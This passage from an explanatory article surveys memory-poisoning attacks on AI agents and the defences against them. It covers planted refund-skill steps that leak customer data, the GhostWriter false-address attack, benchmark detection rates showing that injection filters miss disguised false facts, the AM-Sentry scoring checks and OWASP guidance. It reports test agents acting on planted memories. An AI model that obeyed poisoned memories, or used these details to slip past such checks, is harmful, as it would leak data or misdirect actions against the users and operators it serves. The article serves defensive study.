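The researchers divide long-term memory into three types. Factual memory holds statements, experience memory holds records of past tasks and their outcomes, and procedural memory holds sets of steps, often called skills, that the agent loads and follows. They regard procedural memory as the most valuable target because it directly controls what the agent does.

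The agent still has to reason from a false fact, so a wrong return window does harm only on late returns. But if the shop agent's refund skill contained a step that sends the customer's details to an outside address, the agent would send them on every refund, because the point of a skill is to avoid working out the steps again.

A planted step can also become harder to remove. Hermes Agent revises its skills as it uses them and treats any step that ran without an error as confirmed. Later steps may come to rely on the planted step's output, so deleting that step might break the refund process.

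The case for guarding skills first depends on how much damage a skill can do each time it runs, which MPBench didn't measure. Among the disguised attacks, planted skills changed later behaviour most often, in 61.7% of cases where the write succeeded. But the two kinds of command did so even more often, so these rates alone aren't a reason to guard procedural memory first.

### Why filters for prompt injection miss poisoned memories

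Many operators already screen outside text for prompt injection. MPBench tested four such defences, ranging from PIGuard, an 86-million-parameter classifier, to PromptArmor, which uses a 70-billion-parameter language model. It then retrained or adapted three of them for memory poisoning. Results are given as percentages.

| Defence | Attacks caught | False alarms | Recognisable attacks caught | Disguised attacks caught |
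|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.3 | 0.3 | 51.7 | 18.3 |
| PIGuard, retrained | 47.7 | 5.3 | 48.3 | 46.7 |
| DataFilter | 23.0 | 53.3 | 28.9 | 10.7 |
| CommandSans | 52.3 | 45.0 | 68.3 | 28.3 |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61.0 | 8.7 | 72.8 | 43.3 |
| PromptArmor | 67.7 | 1.0 | 84.4 | 42.5 |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.6 | 2.7 | 74.5 | 42.3 |

Every defence caught fewer than half of the disguised attacks. These filters look for instructions to the agent, and a false statement about the shop's policy contains none. CorruptRAG's texts got past an injection detector for the same reason. Input filters also check only what the agent reads, but the entry saved to memory may be the model's own summary, in wording the filter never checked.

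After retraining, CommandSans caught more attacks and its false alarms fell from 45.0% to 8.7%. PIGuard went from catching 18.3% of disguised attacks to 46.7%. A filter can evidently learn something about false facts, though not enough to rely on. The researchers are therefore too gloomy when they say that retraining brought no meaningful improvement and that the weakness is structural.

Even PromptArmor's 1% false-alarm rate could be a burden. If one document in 1,000 carried an attack, an operator would see about 15 false alarms for each attack caught.

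### Checks at the point of writing

The researchers recommend checking entries when the agent saves them, because software can then compare each entry with what the agent is allowed to store. In the simplest version, a narrow rule might let the shop's agent save customers' delivery preferences but never return policies, email addresses or payment details. Those belong in a database that the agent can read but not change.

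MPBench also recommends recording where each entry came from, so that the agent could give less weight to entries from untrusted sources or quarantine them. The software has to record the source as the text arrives, since the model may get the source wrong later.

Labelling gets harder when the agent combines text from different sources. A summary of a conversation that included a supplier's email is partly the owner's words and partly the supplier's. The cautious choice is to give the summary the trust level of its least trusted source, but an agent that reads email all day would soon have little trusted memory left. Records of the agent's own actions also need careful labels. In MemoryDojo, an agent that obeyed a planted instruction left a record of having done so. Labelling that record as the agent's own work would make the planted content look trustworthy, so the label has to trace back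 to the original email.

A more direct check is to ask the user before saving an entry. This could work for the few entries that affect money, contacts or procedures, provided the request shows the exact text and its source. MPBench's conditional commands suggest that a "yes" in the conversation should never count as approval, because the user may have meant it as an answer to something else.

Any check has to cover every channel into memory. Guidance from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lists it as a common mistake to validate input from the public interface but skip tool outputs, messages from other agents and the consolidation of old memories.

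### GhostWriter and AM-Sentry

In *When Agents Remember Too Much* (July 2026), researchers at New Mexico State University tested checks both when an agent writes to memory and when it retrieves from it. In their attack, GhostWriter, the attacker sends an office assistant an email or calendar invitation containing a false detail, such as a new address for a colleague. When the user later asks for an ordinary task, such as messaging that colleague, the assistant may send the message to the attacker.

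They ran 16 scenarios five times each on five memory systems and four language models, with a memory built from a simulated working week. With no defence, the attacker's text got into memory in about 98% of tests, and the agents acted on it in about 60%. (The researchers' wording leaves open whether the 60% covers all tests or only those where the agent retrieved the text.)

ExpeL was the least affected system, with rates of 28% to 63%. It stores records of past tasks, which the researchers think it treats as examples to consider rather than facts to rely on. So a memory of past actions isn't always more dangerous than a memory of statements, though ExpeL's records are experience memory, not skills that the agent runs as written. But ExpeL was by far the most likely to obey an ordinary prompt injection, which succeeded in 92% of tests.

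The defence, AM-Sentry, has three levels of strictness for saving. The loosest asks a language model whether an entry seems useful, and the middle one also weighs its source and type. At the strictest level, a model scores each entry from 0 to 1 on seven points, with higher scores being safer. The system rejects the entry at once if its score for potential harm, s₁, is below 0.6. Otherwise it calculates

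F = 0.6 × (s₂ + s₃)/2 + 0.4 × (s₄ + s₅ + s₆ + s₇)/4

Here s₂ concerns sensitive data and s₃ concerns how far the source deserves trust. The rest cover contradictions with other memories, instructions, whether anyone can verify the claim, and likely usefulness. The system rejects the entry if F is below 0.4. Otherwise, a second model looks for signs that the text has manipulated the first model.

Suppose a colleague emails to move a meeting, and the email gets a harm score of 0.9, which counts as safe. It contains no sensitive data (1.0), comes from an internal source (0.8), and scores 0.5, 1.0, 0.5 and 1.0 on the rest. F is then 0.54 + 0.30 = 0.84, and the entry goes on to the second model. An email from a stranger that redirects payments should fail the first test, whatever its other scores.

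Politely worded false statements were the hardest to detect. PromptArmor, running on GPT-5.4-mini, caught 85% of GhostWriter's open instructions but only 6% of these statements. The loosest level of AM-Sentry admitted 80% or more of them with the three commercially hosted models, and the middle level still admitted most. The strictest level admitted an average of 15%, but 77% with the small model Llama 3.1 8B as judge, so how well the checklist works depends on the model that fills it in.

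AM-Sentry can also screen memories on retrieval, dropping any that are irrelevant, contain instructions to the agent, contradict trusted information, or contain unverifiable claims from untrusted sources. With the strictest level combined with this screen, the attack succeeded in under 12% of tests on each of the three hosted models and 20% on Llama. The screen clearly helped Llama, but its effect on the other three is harder to judge because agents acted on poison only about 60% of the time anyway, and 60% of 15% is already 9%.

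The defences made the agents only slightly less useful. The researchers asked the agents to recall facts from the simulated week and carry out tasks based on them, including facts that had changed, such as a postponed deadline. With A-Mem, either the strictest level or the screen lowered the score for matching a reference answer by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tool calls stayed about as accurate. A real inbox would probably be harder, because it contains many legitimate messages from strangers that change an address or a price. The system also needs one or two extra model calls for every entry it considers saving, and another when it retrieves.

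The attackers in these tests didn't know about AM-Sentry, so the low success rates are evidence about an unprepared attacker. PipePoison showed how much an attacker can gain by rehearsing. The researchers also say they chose the weights in the formula by intuition.

### Combining the retrieved records

Checks on individual entries can miss an entry that a later request might make harmful. Under the rules of the MemPoison benchmark, a defence that runs when an entry is written has access to the entry, its context and its source, but not to later requests. A defence that runs at retrieval can change only the set of records that the agent is about to read.

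RobustRAG, which Xiang and colleagues introduced in 2024, works on that set as a whole. In its method, isolate-then-aggregate, the model answers the question separately from each retrieved passage, and the system combines the answers, for example by keeping only keywords that appear in enough of them. A poisoned passage can spoil one answer but can't affect how the model reads the other passages. That should make RobustRAG a good defence against CorruptRAG, whose poisoned passage discredits the other passages in the prompt.

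Suppose the system retrieves K records, of which m are poisoned. The attacker's answer gets at most m votes, and the correct answer gets up to K − m. If one of five records is poisoned, the correct answer can win by four votes to one. If all five are poisoned, it gets no votes, and no method of combining the answers can recover it. In more than half of AgentPoison's tests on the ReAct agent, every retrieved record was poisoned.

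Voting also suits public facts better than private memories. Many web pages may give the year a bridge opened, but perhaps only one record notes that a certain customer is allergic to latex, and a vote could discard it. The GhostWriter paper makes a related objection to A-MemGuard, a defence that looks for consensus among the lines of reasoning that different memories suggest. It points out that a memory made up of facts has no comparable lines of reasoning. Voting at every step of an agent's loop would also take K model calls per step instead of one.

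### Limits on what the agent can do

Some defences work even if the poison has reached the agent's reasoning. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, recommends requiring the user's explicit approval for tool calls that involve money, medicine or administration. It also suggests granting access to a tool only while a task needs it.

The strongest limits don't depend on the model's judgement. The refund tool could take the 30-day limit from a protected database and refuse late refunds, even if an attacker has changed the shop's policy page or what the agent remembers. It could also pay only to the original card and cap the daily total.

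Such limits complement AM-Sentry because a false statement that seems plausible to one language model may seem plausible to another, while a spending cap applies however plausible the statement is. They don't prevent slanted answers or harmful actions that stay under the cap. Approval becomes less reliable when people see too many requests and start to approve them without checking. OWASP suggests automating low-risk approvals and reserving human review for actions with serious consequences.

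### What OWASP asks for

OWASP (2025) included Memory & Context Poisoning (ASI06) in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of the most critical risks compiled with help from more than 100 contributors. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), a co-lead of the entry asks developers to scrutinise anything an agent keeps and reuses as closely as they do credentials and code execution paths. This includes settings files and automatic scripts, which MemoryTrap also changed.

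OWASP's longer guide, *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations*, is more specific. It recommends scanning new entries for anomalies, recording their sources, keeping sessions separate, limiting how long memories last, and checking new knowledge against trusted sources before saving it. In one example, which is close to the shop's situation, an attacker puts false refund policies into a memory that several customer-service agents share. The guide doesn't measure how well these defences work. A user's preferences would also be difficult to check against trusted sources, since the user is often the only source.

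In *Preventing Memory and Context Poisoning in AI Agents*, Velida quotes nine guidelines from ASI06 and checks a hobby health-tracking assistant against each. According to this account, the guidelines also include expiring unverified memories and stopping agents from automatically saving their own output as trusted memory. Read strictly, the second guideline would rule out agents like RAP, which improve by saving their successful runs. A workable compromise is to save those runs as unverified until a test or a person confirms them.

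Velida's assistant kept each conversation separate and didn't store raw tool results, but it didn't scan new entries, expire conversations or assign trust scores. Some of these defences may soon take less work to add. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* describes an open-source tool, OWASP's reference implementation for ASI06, that screens every read and write.

OWASP's guide also recommends regular snapshots of the memory so that an operator can restore an earlier state after an attack. But a planted memory may lie unused for weeks, and restoring a snapshot from before the attack also erases everything the agent has legitimately learned since. Provenance records would let the operator delete only the entries that trace back to the attacker's text. *MemSecBench* (2026) tests this kind of repair directly, following 310 cases from the first write to the attempt to make the agent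 forget.
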